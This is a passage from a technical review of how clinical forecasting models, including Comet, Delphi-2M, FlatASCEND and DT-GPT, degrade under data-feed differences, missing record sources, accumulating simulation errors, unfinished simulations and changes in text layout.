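This design separates population shift from differences in the data feed. The first two rows share a data source but differ in patients and care, while the last two cover the same stays and differ only in source. The change of year raised AUROC by 0.005 and the live feed lowered it by 0.016, so AUROC was 0.011 lower in live use than in the previous year. Almost all of the deterioration in the Brier score came from the change of year.

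The researchers attribute the 0.016 fall in AUROC mainly to the feed, but the fall was not statistically significant. Only 188 of the patients developed the infection, so the true effect could be zero or considerably larger than the one measured.

The averages understate how much individual forecasts changed. The live and warehouse risks had a correlation of 0.9, but they differed by more than 0.5 for 46 stays. In 41 of those stays, the live feed had failed on many days. Of the model's inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

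To find the cause, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version, using data from the first half of the study. Replacing medication history had the largest effect, raising AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, while replacing laboratory results or vital signs slightly lowered it. Even records of past medications could differ between the two versions, because the live system had to add newer tables for records that had not yet reached the warehouse, and it identified earlier inpatient stays by codes that staff can revise.

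Some differences came from software faults, such as the two systems translating location codes differently. Others came from normal hospital work. Doctors change the start and end dates of medications, laboratories rename tests after initial results, and flags for abnormal results can appear up to a day late. Most changes to the warehouse records happen within 30 days of discharge. In response, the researchers used records of the medications nurses gave rather than those doctors ordered, because staff often cancel or change orders.

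Comet's tokenizer includes orders but not administrations. If a historical database removes cancelled orders, Comet was trained on a cleaner list than a live system can provide. A live prompt might then show two antibiotics where the final record shows one.

The loss in Michigan was far smaller than the 0.323 that Yang and colleagues measured, probably largely because the Michigan model used diagnoses from earlier stays but none from the current one, so it couldn't depend on codes that arrive after discharge. The study also tested only one model at one hospital, and a generative model that reads the full sequence of recent events might be more sensitive. Epic's published evaluations of Comet and Curiosity-0826-4B use only historical records, and Nagarathnam and colleagues call for prospective studies before routine clinical use.

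### When a whole source is missing

Sometimes a record lacks an entire source of diagnoses. UK Biobank, which supplied Delphi-2M's training data, combines hospital admissions, primary care records, cancer and death registries, and participants' own reports, but not every source covers every person or period. A participant with no linked hospital records may have spent weeks in hospital, but the timeline will lack the hospital diagnoses.

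Delphi-2M receives no label for the source of a diagnosis, but some diseases appear almost entirely in hospital records, so the diagnosis itself can indicate the source. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model predicted such diseases at rates ten times higher, on average, for people whose histories included other hospital diagnoses. For example, hospitals supplied 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted a rate eight times higher for people with any other hospital data.

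An invented dataset shows how missing records can produce such a gap. Suppose everyone has a 1% yearly risk of a disease that only hospitals record. Of every 100 people, 40 have no hospital records in the dataset, 30 have hospital records with an earlier diagnosis, and 30 have hospital records without one. The dataset therefore shows no earlier hospital diagnosis for 70 people, but the disease can be recorded for only 30 of them. Their recorded risk is 30/70 of 1%, or about 0.43%, compared with 1% for people with an earlier diagnosis. A model that fits these data well will predict a risk 2.3 times higher for the second group, although both groups have the same true risk.

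The real gap also reflects illness, since people who have been in hospital are sicker on average. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some associations may be genuine but conclude that others appear to be artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data. They compare different people, so they can't separate the two causes. Deleting the hospital diagnoses from some participants' prompts and running the model again would show how strongly the forecasts depend on that source, though it would also remove real medical information.

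In live use, the error depends on which records the clinic can supply. If a family doctor's system has not received a patient's hospital letters, its prompt to Delphi-2M would lack hospital diagnoses, and the model would probably underestimate the risk of septicaemia. If a system holds only hospital records, the model could overestimate the risk of diseases that appear mostly in those records.

The Danish test provides limited reassurance. Its diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, a different mix of sources from UK Biobank's. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If the change of source had doubled everyone's predicted risk of septicaemia, the ranking and the AUROC for that disease would have stayed the same.

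## Errors that accumulate during simulation, and simulations that never finish

Even a correctly written prompt leads to a mismatch once a simulation begins. In training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in a real patient's record, but in a simulation only the first prediction is based entirely on real data. The tenth is based on the prompt and nine generated tokens, and late in a long simulation the generated tokens can outnumber the real ones.

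### Predicting from a generated history

Language model researchers call this gap exposure bias. It would be harmless in a perfect model, because histories generated with the right probabilities would have the same patterns as real ones. Actual models are slightly wrong at each step, and the errors add up. Suppose a patient has 20 visits ahead, each with a 1% chance of a first diagnosis of kidney disease. The chance of a diagnosis by the last visit is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If the model's estimate is 1.5% per visit, the diagnosis will appear in about 26.1% of its simulations.

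The training loss sets a limit on this kind of error, but a loose one. Let δ be the average amount by which the model's loss per token exceeds a perfect model's on real continuations of the prompt. Over T tokens the excess adds up to Tδ. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any outcome within those tokens can differ from the true probability by at most

√(Tδ / 2).

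Even with a δ of 0.0001, the limit on the error is 10 percentage points for 200 tokens and 32 points for 2,000. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be far smaller, but a low loss on real histories is a weaker guarantee of accuracy for longer simulations.

### How one wrong event spreads

Some generated events are malformed, such as a laboratory test without a value. Waxler and colleagues counted such events in Comet's one-year simulations. They treated a diagnosis or drug order as invalid if its tokens did not form a real code, and a visit header as invalid if the department's specialty did not directly follow the visit-start token.

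| Invalid events | Comet, 62 million parameters | Comet, 119 million | Comet, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.057% | 0.029% | 0.011% |
| Drug orders | 0.037% | 0.023% | 0.0087% |
| Laboratory results | 0.0016% | 0.0009% | 0.0002% |
| Visit headers | 0.012% | 0.011% | 0.006% |

Even error rates this low can matter over a whole simulation. In Comet's data, 2,000 tokens contain about 225 diagnoses on average. If errors were independent, 12% of the smallest model's simulations of that length would contain at least one invalid diagnosis, compared with 2.4% of the largest model's.

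The true error rates may be somewhat higher. The researchers discarded simulations that did not reach one year within 2,000 tokens, and these crowded simulations may contain more errors than the rest. The check also covers only the form of individual events, so it would accept a diagnosis of prostate cancer in a woman.

A malformed event stays in the history, so the model predicts every later token from a sequence that the training tokenizer could not have produced. The model may recover at the next visit or drift further from realistic records, and the published error rates don't show which is more common.

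A well-formed but wrong event could do more harm. Suppose a simulation of the invented patient's future includes heart failure. The next tokens are then likely to be ones common in the records of heart-failure patients, such as a cardiology visit and a diuretic. The diagnosis code also becomes likely to reappear, because records often repeat chronic diagnoses. Some similar patients do develop heart failure, so a single simulation that includes it is not an error. But if the diagnosis appears in too many of the simulations, the events that usually follow it will be too common as well.

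A faulty prompt can start this process at the first step. If a unit error puts a normal creatinine result in the top bin, the model may generate a kidney diagnosis and a visit to a kidney specialist. It then predicts later events from several tokens that agree with the error instead of just the original false result. A real patient's next creatinine result would probably be normal and contradict the false one, but the simulation draws its next result from probabilities that the false one has already shifted.

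Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) show in *FlatASCEND* how strongly simulations can depend on the way a prompt is written. Their model, also called FlatASCEND, has 14.5 million parameters and generates each event together with the time since the last one. For 200 MIMIC-IV patients, they simulated the future with and without a drug and measured how far the drug shifted a later laboratory result, in quintiles (fifths of the test's results). They then repeated the comparison after shuffling almost all of the prompt's tokens.

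| Drug and test | Shift with the normal prompt | Shift with the shuffled prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid, glucose | +0.155 | +0.077 |
| Diuretic, potassium | −0.048 | −0.022 (not significant) |
| Insulin, glucose | +0.047 | +0.054 |

Steroids raise glucose and many diuretics lower potassium. The model predicted both effects, and shuffling roughly halved them. The model also linked insulin to higher glucose, although insulin lowers it, probably because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high. Shuffling barely changed that association. The researchers conclude that the model uses the individual patient's history for the two correct effects and a general pattern in the training data for the wrong one.

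This is one of the few experiments that change only how the prompt is written. But a shuffled history is far more disordered than anything a faulty hospital pipeline is likely to produce, and the experiment measured responses to drugs, not forecast accuracy.

Some models also lose the real history as they simulate. Solo and colleagues, who reproduced the ETHOS system, note that it has a fixed-length sliding context window. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out an old one. A long enough simulation can therefore push out all the patient's real events and continue from generated ones alone.

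Some evidence suggests that errors stay manageable over a year. In the largest Comet model, the predicted chance of having no hospital admission differed from the observed frequency by 1.7 percentage points on average, and the predicted chance of having no office visit differed by 4.3 points. This test also left out unfinished simulations and included only patients with a recorded visit more than a year after the prompt ended, so it excluded people who had died or left the health system by then.

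### Simulations that cover too little time

Sainsbury and colleagues trained separate versions of FlatASCEND on hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV and on INSPECT, an outpatient dataset of 19,000 patients. To test the timing, they generated 200 tokens for each of 200 patients per dataset and compared them with the patients' real continuations. The table gives times in days.

| | Hospital, generated | Hospital, real | Outpatient, generated | Outpatient, real |
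|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap between events | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Mean gap between events | 0.28 | 0.26 | 7.19 | 15.56 |
| Median total time | 3 | 4 | 10 | 154 |

The outpatient simulations covered a median of 10 days, while the real records covered 154. The typical gap between events was still about right, and the simulated and real distributions of gaps scored 0.993 out of 1 on a measure of overlap. Such measures mostly reflect short gaps, which are by far the most common. The model generated too few gaps of more than 30 days, and these account for most of the time in an outpatient record. For example, a record with 38 gaps of three hours and two of 75 days lasts about 155 days, but only about five without the two long gaps.

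Such a model needs many more tokens to reach a distant horizon, so more of its simulations will stop early. Those that reach one year will tend to contain too many events, which could inflate the predicted risk of almost any outcome.

The test doesn't show whether the error accumulated. FlatASCEND draws each gap from a log-normal distribution with an extra chance of zero, and this distribution may fit long gaps poorly even after a real history. Comparing the model's predicted gaps after real histories with those in its simulations would distinguish between the two explanations.

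Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, which describes a simulator from Tokyo trained on the records of about 350,000 patients of one university hospital. They ran 256 seven-day simulations from each of 103,579 points in hospital stays. Of these roughly 26.5 million simulations, only two had not finished after 7,000 steps. For all eight outcomes they tested, including death, discharge and blood transfusion, the predicted number of events was close to the actual number.

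Unfinished simulations are therefore not inevitable with this method. However, seven days in hospital are easier to simulate than two years of outpatient care because they contain few long gaps and require generating fewer tokens.

### Running out of tokens

Comet's developers usually limited each simulation to 2,000 tokens, enough for about 113 visits at the training data's average of 17.7 tokens per visit. Most patients make far fewer visits than that in two years, but a patient who has dialysis three times a week makes 156 a year, so the simulation would cover less than nine months. Curiosity-0826-4B often has a limit of 4,000 tokens, but it uses 29.3 tokens per visit, so its simulations have room for only about a fifth more visits than Comet's.

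Developers have to decide how to count a simulation that stops before the horizon without the outcome. Waxler and colleagues leave it out. Let A be the number of simulations that contain the outcome by the horizon, and B the number that reach the horizon without it. The estimated risk is

A / (A + B).

If A and B are both zero, the researchers exclude the patient from the evaluation.

Suppose 10 of 100 simulations contain the outcome, 60 reach the horizon without it and 30 stop early. The estimate is 10/70, or 14.3%. If none of the 30 would have produced the outcome, the model's risk is 10/100, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 40/100, or 40%. The formula in effect assumes that the unfinished simulations would have had the outcome at the same rate as the others.

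As with a faulty prompt, more simulations reduce the random error around 14.3% but don't narrow this range.

The bias can go either way. Suppose first that stopping early is unrelated to risk. Every simulation has a 20% chance of the outcome, spread evenly over a year, and 40 of 100 run out of tokens at six months. Of the 60 complete simulations, 12 contain the outcome and 48 don't. Four of the 40 short simulations contain the outcome, and the formula drops the other 36. The estimate is 16/64, or 25%, which is too high because a short simulation counts only if it contains the outcome.

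Now suppose that the 40 short simulations describe a much sicker patient, with frequent visits and a 60% risk over the year, and that they run out of tokens at three months. By then, six of them contain the outcome. The 60 complete simulations have a 10% risk, so six of them contain it too. Excluding the 34 short simulations without the outcome gives an estimate of 12/66, or 18%. If all 100 simulations had covered the full year, the estimate would have been 30%.

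Discarding every unfinished simulation, even those that already contain the outcome, produces different errors:

| Why simulations stop early | Model's risk if all finished | A / (A + B) | Only complete simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to risk | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Sicker futures use more tokens | 30% | 18% | 10% |

Waxler and colleagues seem to have used the stricter rule in their evaluations of patients starting drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. They report discarding simulations that did not reach the horizon and mention no exception for those that already contained the outcome.

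Standard survival analysis uses each simulation until it stops. It would give the correct 20% when stopping is unrelated to risk, but only about 15% for the mixture with sicker futures, because it assumes the stopped simulations would have continued like the rest. The only full solution is for every simulation to reach the horizon, and Waxler and colleagues call for work on this.

### Retries and discards in Curiosity

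Nagarathnam and colleagues gave Curiosity-0826-4B larger limits than Comet and, for some tasks, further attempts to reach the horizon.

| Forecast | Simulations per case | Token limit | Retries | Simulations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of an outpatient visit | 60 | 3,000 | 4 | no death and short of one year |
| Death within 30 days of entering hospice | 60 | 2,000 | 3 | no death and short of the horizon |
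| New asthma, asthma attack or sickle cell crisis within two years | 60 | 4,000 | up to 2 | still incomplete after retries |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days | 80 | 1,500 | none stated | no readmission and short of 30 days |
| Length of hospital stay | 20 | 3,000 | none stated | no visit-end token |
| Laboratory value after 60–120 days | 64 | 4,000 | none stated | do not cover the 60–120 days |

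In the mortality forecasts, a retry extends the unfinished simulation. This is better than replacing it with a new one, which would bias the sample toward futures with few events. It is unclear from the description of Comet's retries whether its developers extended or replaced unfinished simulations.

According to Nagarathnam and colleagues, simulations that cover more calendar time or have many events close together are more likely to be discarded, which makes the remaining simulations less representative. The events that make a simulation long are often signs of illness, so the loss probably affects the sickest patients most. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the researchers say further validation should assess completion rates, among other things.

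For length of stay, the direction of the bias is easier to predict. The forecast is the median of 20 simulated stays. If the eight longest run out of tokens, the median of the other 12 lies between the sixth and seventh shortest stays instead of between the tenth and eleventh. The forecast will be too short, especially for complicated admissions. The missing visit-end tokens described earlier would have worsened this problem, because a simulation without one never counts as finished.

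Deaths can also distort the readmission forecast. In Curiosity-0826-4B's data, a recorded death ends the timeline. Suppose 10 of 100 simulated patients return to hospital, five die at home before day 30 and 85 reach day 30. Taken literally, the rule discards the five deaths and gives 10/95, or 10.5%, instead of 10%. The difference would be much larger for patients near the end of life.

Format mismatch can make both problems worse. If a prompt wrongly suggests kidney failure, the simulated patient will have more visits and tests, and more simulations will run out of tokens before they finish. The forecast then changes both because the model simulates a different patient and because a different set of simulations finishes and is counted.

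### Training on the model's own output

Training on generated histories as well as real ones can reduce the gap between the two. Sainsbury and colleagues replaced about half of each training sequence with a continuous stretch of FlatASCEND's own output. In the version that introduced this method, the overlap between event types in generated and real data rose from 0.536 to 0.843, where 1 is complete overlap.

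The gain is less impressive than it looks. On a similar measure, a trivial model that draws tokens at random by overall frequency scored 0.842 for hospital data and 0.915 for outpatient data. FlatASCEND's final version scored 0.989 and 0.857, so it did worse than the trivial model on outpatient data. This final version also covered 10 days instead of 154.

The researchers blocked the tokens for death and the end of the sequence to prevent the generated stretches from ending too soon. The model therefore had no practice with generated histories that end in death. The method also covers only the model's own errors, so a hospital's missing time tokens or wrong units would still be unfamiliar to the model.

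### Getting more from each simulation

SCOPE and REACH, the two estimators that use the outcome's probability at every step, need fewer simulations. When Solo and colleagues reproduced the ETHOS system, 11 simulations with SCOPE or 10 with REACH ranked patients by risk of hospital death as well as 100 ordinary simulations did. For admission to intensive care, SCOPE needed 89 and REACH needed 82. The researchers suggest the gain is smaller because earlier tokens usually signal an intensive care admission, leaving less uncertainty for the methods to remove.

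Both methods still depend on generated histories. Their proofs assume that every simulation ends, but Solo and colleagues stopped each one at discharge or at 10,000 tokens. If a developer keeps a simulation that stopped early, the estimator adds up only the risk before that point, so the missing months count as zero risk. REACH could also lengthen some simulations when the outcome is death. An ordinary simulation ends when the patient dies, but REACH blocks the death token, so the simulation has to continue to the horizon.

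Needing fewer simulations could help indirectly, because a developer who runs 10 simulations instead of 100 can run each one for longer with the same compute. However, both estimators would be difficult to apply directly to Comet's diagnoses, because they require the outcome to be a single token and Comet uses up to three tokens for a diagnosis.

### Forecasting without simulation

Other models avoid simulation. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) presents RAVEN, a model with 144 million parameters trained on a dataset of 1.29 million patients from NYU Langone Health in New York. Given a patient's history and the time of the next visit, RAVEN predicts all the events of that visit at once. To forecast a disease two years ahead, the researchers add a token for a visit at that time, run the network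 once, and combine its scores for the disease's codes.

They compared RAVEN with three models they trained to simulate, using 64 simulations per case. The table shows the average AUROC for the first onset of seven conditions, including dementia, heart failure and pancreatic cancer.

| Horizon | RAVEN | Simulation models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.780 | 0.626–0.662 |
| 5 years | 0.752 | 0.638–0.659 |

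Increasing the number of simulations to 256 did not close the gap, so random sampling error is not the main cause. Accumulated errors may be the main cause, but RAVEN also has a different training objective. It gives less weight to diagnoses a patient already has, which encourages the model to learn about new diseases. The comparison can't separate the benefit of this objective from the benefit of avoiding simulation.

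The result also doesn't show that all simulation models do badly. The largest Comet model reached an AUROC of 0.891 for new heart failure within two years, compared with RAVEN's 0.857. The two tests used different patients, and RAVEN's was harder in one respect because it excluded disease that began in the first year.

A RAVEN score also differs from a simulated risk because it describes the codes at a visit on a given date, whereas a two-year risk covers the whole period up to that date. Such a score can rank patients well without being a correct probability.

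The model in *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) takes a patient's history and a question as input. The question specifies a code and a time window, such as the next 30 days or the period until discharge, and the model outputs the probability that the code will occur in that window. In training, it answered randomly generated questions about the futures of real patients, so it never had to continue from its own output.

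EveryQuery's average AUROC was 14.3% higher than a simulation model's on MIMIC-IV and 12.7% higher on data from a large academic medical center. On a third, smaller dataset, the two models performed about equally. EveryQuery's advantage was largest for rare outcomes, and it needed 582 times less computation to make its predictions.

The simulation model may have been at a disadvantage. It ran only 20 simulations per patient, whereas Comet's and Gao and colleagues' simulation models kept improving up to about 64 simulations. Its sequences were also limited to 1,024 tokens, and the patient's history could take up 256 of them. That left only 768 tokens for the future when the history was full, so unfinished simulations may have degraded forecasts over long periods.

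Direct prediction avoids unfinished simulations, but unfinished patient records can cause a similar bias in training. EveryQuery defines the answer to a question as "no" if the code doesn't appear in the window. If a patient moved away after six months, a question about the next two years could receive a false "no". Developers have to exclude such cases or adjust for them.

RAVEN and EveryQuery also depend on a correctly written prompt. A creatinine result in the wrong bin distorts their output as it would Comet's, although the error affects one prediction instead of thousands of generated tokens. EveryQuery calculates each event's hour by adding up the time tokens in the record, so a missing token puts events on the wrong dates. It keeps only the last 256 events, and its vocabulary is specific to one institution. RAVEN's input includes the forecast horizon, given as the date of a future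 visit. If software supplied that date in the wrong unit, the model would return a forecast for a different horizon.

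## Language models that read records as text

A program can also write a patient's record as ordinary text for a large language model such as DT-GPT. The text's wording, order, date format and level of detail can differ between training and use, just as token rules can.

### From database rows to text

Researchers call the conversion of records to text serialisation. A program usually fills in a template and may join the result to free text. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), for example, combines named values with clinical notes in one passage.

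The table shows the invented patient's record in three layouts, with slashes for line breaks.

| Layout | The record as text | What it drops or adds |
|---|---|---|
| List, newest first | Emergency visit / Metformin / Hemoglobin A1c (%): 8.4 / Type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar / Office visit / Female / Age: 58 | Drops the dates, and with them the four-month gap |
| Table | date, item, value, unit / 2021-03-07, age, 58, years / 2021-03-07, sex, female, / 2021-03-07, E11.65, / 2021-03-07, hemoglobin A1c, 8.4, % / 2021-03-07, metformin, / 2021-07-03, emergency visit, | Keeps the dates but drops the diagnosis's name, and adds empty cells |
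| Prose | A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes had a hemoglobin A1c of 8.4%, so her internist prescribed metformin. Four months later she came to the emergency department. | Drops the exact dates and adds a reason for the prescription |

None of these would cause an error, because a language model's tokenizer splits unfamiliar strings into shorter pieces, down to single characters if necessary, so it can encode any text. This is useful when a hospital has its own name for a test, because the name stays in the prompt and the model may be able to interpret it. But the tokenizer also accepts ambiguous text. The patient's two visits are dated 03/07/2021 and 07/03/2021 in American style. A model fine-tuned on British records could read these as 3 July and 7 March, which would put the emergency visit before the office visit.

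Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, in this case on records written with one template. That template is f_train, so the definition of format mismatch applies directly. A language model that has not been fine-tuned has learned from text in many layouts, so it has no single f_train, and only experiments can show which layouts suit it.

### DT-GPT

Makarov and colleagues built DT-GPT's input from a template containing the patient's visits in chronological order, demographic data, the dates to forecast, and an instruction. The template leaves out tests the patient didn't have, so missing values don't need to be filled in. The output is JSON, a text format that labels each value. The researchers fine-tuned BioMistral, a biomedical language model, and computed the training loss only on the output, so DT-GPT, unlike Comet, did not learn from predicting the record itself during fine-tuning.

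They tested it on three datasets. The errors below are average absolute errors divided by each variable's standard deviation, so lower is better.

| | Lung cancer | Intensive care | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16,496 | 35,131 | 1,140 |
| Forecast | six blood measures, weekly for up to 13 weeks after starting a therapy | magnesium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, hourly for 24 hours | three cognitive scores, every 6 months for 24 months |
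| DT-GPT | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Best competing model | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Repeating the last value | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| BioMistral, untuned | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1.23 |

DT-GPT's lead over the best competitor was small, at 1.3% to 3.4%, and statistically significant only for lung cancer and intensive care. Its lead over the untuned language models was much larger. BioMistral without fine-tuning did worse than repeating each patient's last value, and Qwen3-32B, a general model more than four times as large, did about as well as that baseline. Fine-tuning taught DT-GPT both the template and how these measurements usually change, so the comparison can't show how much of its gain over the untuned models came from familiarity with the format.

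Average error can also hide poor performance on specific cases. In lung cancer patients, DT-GPT's forecasts detected hemoglobin below the normal range with an AUROC of 0.793, but detected dangerously low hemoglobin (below 7.5 g/dL) with an AUROC of 0.506, close to chance.

Makarov and colleagues also damaged the prompts of 200 lung cancer patients and ran the same trained model on them, so this experiment measures the effect of changing the input. In one test, they deleted data at random from records already missing 94.4% of possible values, and the error rose only after they had removed more than 20%. In the other, they inserted, deleted or replaced random characters anywhere in the text, including dates, test names and values, and performance fell significantly only after 25 errors per patient.

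These results suggest that typing mistakes do little harm, but they are weaker evidence about a faulty pipeline. Random errors in a long text mostly hit unimportant characters and differ from patient to patient, whereas a pipeline that reversed day and month or left out units would make the same mistake in every record. The researchers did not test such mistakes or a different template. An average over 200 patients could also hide a large change in the forecast for one patient, such as one whose latest hemoglobin was changed from 12.1 to 2.1 by a typing error.

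Errors in the output are easier to catch. When the researchers used DT-GPT to forecast 69 variables it had not been fine-tuned to predict, they could extract a trajectory from 81,004 of 81,918 outputs, and software can flag the 1% that failed.

### Comparing layouts on Stanford records

In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) tested text layouts for patient records on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with records of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 prediction tasks. They used the language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B to convert the text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise it. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings for each task.

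Their standard layout is a plain list with one line per medical code, including the value and unit where available. Each code appears once, at its most recent occurrence, and the text stops at 8,192 tokens. The researchers compared this list with versions that kept each code's first occurrence or added dates. They also tried a more elaborate layout in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists) and converted it to three data formats. The table shows AUROC for three of the four task groups and the average over all four.

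| Layout | Laboratory results | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray findings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, most recent occurrence | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 |
| The same with dates | 0.844 | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| List, first occurrence | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.676 | 0.721 |
| The same with dates | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.703 |
| Markdown | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| JSON | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.764 |
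| XML | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.759 |
| YAML | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.761 |

Keeping first occurrences caused the largest drop, but it also changes the content, not just the format. A potassium result from ten years ago is a poor predictor of the next one. Adding dates didn't help, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that current embedding models make little use of dates in a long list.

The averages for the list, Markdown, JSON, XML and YAML differ by at most 0.010, well within the uncertainty of about ±0.025. The formats differ more within individual task groups. The Markdown layout and its conversions did better than the list on laboratory results and worse on chest X-rays. Layout may not be the reason, because the Markdown version also groups common measurements, shows the last three values of each and marks them as low, normal or high. Formats with more brackets and labels also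 leave less room for the patient's history within 8,192 tokens.

The researchers repeated the main experiment on 387,464 UK Biobank participants. The data lacked values and units, so they used only one layout, a list without either. The language model's average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.736 for CLMBR-T-Base, a token-based model whose vocabulary covered only 16% of the UK Biobank codes. When the language model received only those codes, it scored 0.743, so about half of its advantage came from reading the remaining codes as text.

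### What a refitted classifier can hide

Hegselmann and colleagues trained a new classifier for each layout, which can conceal a large change in the embeddings. If z is a patient's embedding, logistic regression estimates the risk as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b))),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose that changing from a list to JSON adds the same vector d to every patient's embedding. A classifier trained on the JSON embeddings can cancel the change by using b − w·d as its constant, and its predictions will be exactly as good as before.

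A classifier trained on lists cannot adjust when it is given JSON instead. If the format change adds 1 to the log-odds (w·d = 1), a predicted risk of 10% becomes 23% and one of 50% becomes 73%. A shift that is the same for every patient would leave AUROC unchanged, but the shift probably differs between patients, which would also affect their ranking.

A fixed forecasting model is in the same position as the classifier trained on lists, so the similar EHRSHOT scores for lists and JSON don't show that a hospital can safely switch formats.

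### The same patients in a different layout

Some experiments keep both the patients and the model fixed. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gave four untuned language models data from intensive care patients in five layouts, to predict seven outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. *LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) tested whether five models could identify chronic kidney disease in 284 people from a rural district of Bangladesh. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) had models list a patient's current medications from records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Only *REACT-LLM* involves forecasting.

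| Task | Model | Better layout | Worse layout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care outcomes | Qwen3-235B | JSON | comma-separated values | up to 0.064, depending on the measure |
| Intensive care outcomes | Gemini 2 Flash | narrative | comma-separated values | 0.051 in AUROC |
| Kidney disease | Qwen3-8B | list | sentences | 0.78 and 0.62 in balanced accuracy |
| Kidney disease | GPT-4o-mini | list | sentences | 0.77 and 0.70 in balanced accuracy |
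| Current medications | Mistral-7B | narrative | raw JSON | 0.91 and 0.72 in F1 |
| Current medications | Llama-3.3-70B | raw JSON | chronological timeline | 0.996 and 0.874 in F1 |

No layout was best for every model. Comma-separated values, the worst layout for Qwen3-235B, were the best for OpenAI's o3-mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that each model does best with layouts that were common in its training data, but they did not test this. If they are right, a hospital that replaces its language model but keeps the old layout could get less accurate predictions.

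The best layout can change with the length of the record. The kidney disease figures in the table come from prompts with a short selection of each person's data. When Kabir and Munira supplied all 24 variables, GPT-4o-mini did better with sentences (0.75) than with a list (0.70). Only 112 of the 284 people had the disease, so differences this small could be due to chance, but the gap of 0.16 for Qwen3-8B is less likely to be.

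Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of sick people and the share of healthy people that a model classifies correctly. It depends on a cut-off, so a layout that raised or lowered everyone's estimated risk could reduce it without changing how the model ranks people by risk. Mistral-7B scored exactly 0.50 with one combination of list and chat-style prompt, the score a model would get by giving everyone the same answer.

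Rewriting a record can change its medical content by accident. Kabir and Munira illustrate the two layouts with a list that has "History of diabetes: No" and corresponding sentences that describe a patient with diabetes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) checks for this problem. The researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone of descriptions used to decide how urgently someone needs care, then kept only the cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. The models' accuracy still fell on these cases, usually by nearly as much as on the full set.

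*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) is closer to forecasting because it measures changes in estimated risk. Four language models scored psychiatric patients' risk of hospitalisation, and adding clinically insignificant details to the patients' records made all four models' scores significantly less stable. The wording of the question also affected how the scores changed. The study therefore measures sensitivity to irrelevant content as well as to wording.

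Sentence order matters too. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, wrote notes from the structured records of children with suspected appendicitis and then shuffled the sentences. Language models that diagnosed directly from the notes did markedly worse after shuffling. Performance declined less in a hybrid system, where a language model only extracts values from the note, a program discards impossible ones (such as a temperature above 42°C), and a conventional model estimates the risk. This in effect converts every note to one fixed format. The hybrid system's overall accuracy may be inflated, because the extracted variables include length of stay, which nobody knows at diagnosis.

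Some changes in order have almost no effect. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) describes a method in which a language model compares two patients and ranks their risk. Fixing which patient came first, instead of choosing at random, changed the ranking score for intensive care deaths by only 0.001. However, this experiment changed the order of the patients, not the order of events within a record.

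A stable average can also hide changes for individual patients, as *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) points out. If a new record layout corrects ten of 100 answers and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 20 patients got a different answer.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to input format. Wang and colleagues' models were also weak forecasters in general, and usually performed much worse than conventional methods trained on the same data.

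### Where a fact appears in a long record

Language models sometimes miss information in the middle of a long text. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) tests for this effect in MedAlign, a set of clinicians' questions about real patient records that average about 78,000 tokens. The paper divides each record into tenths, from oldest to newest, and compares the accuracy of six language models according to which tenth contains the answer.

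Accuracy was highest (59.5%) when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the input, and lowest (37.6%) when it lay 70–80% of the way through. Basu interprets this 21.9-percentage-point gap as evidence that models lose facts in the middle, but he defines the middle as 30–70%, which makes the worst position an edge. Average accuracy was only 2 points lower in the middle (43.2%) than at the edges (45.2%).

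The larger gap may be mostly noise. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points for each of these two positions. If all ten positions had the same true accuracy and a similar standard error, the best and worst would still differ by about 21 points on average. Basu's interval for the gap excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the highest value minus the lowest can't be negative.

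The experiment also uses different questions at different positions, and some may be harder than others. A better test would place the same fact at different positions in the same record. The models, which include GPT-4 and Vicuna, are several years old. They also answered questions about records, which is a different task from forecasting.

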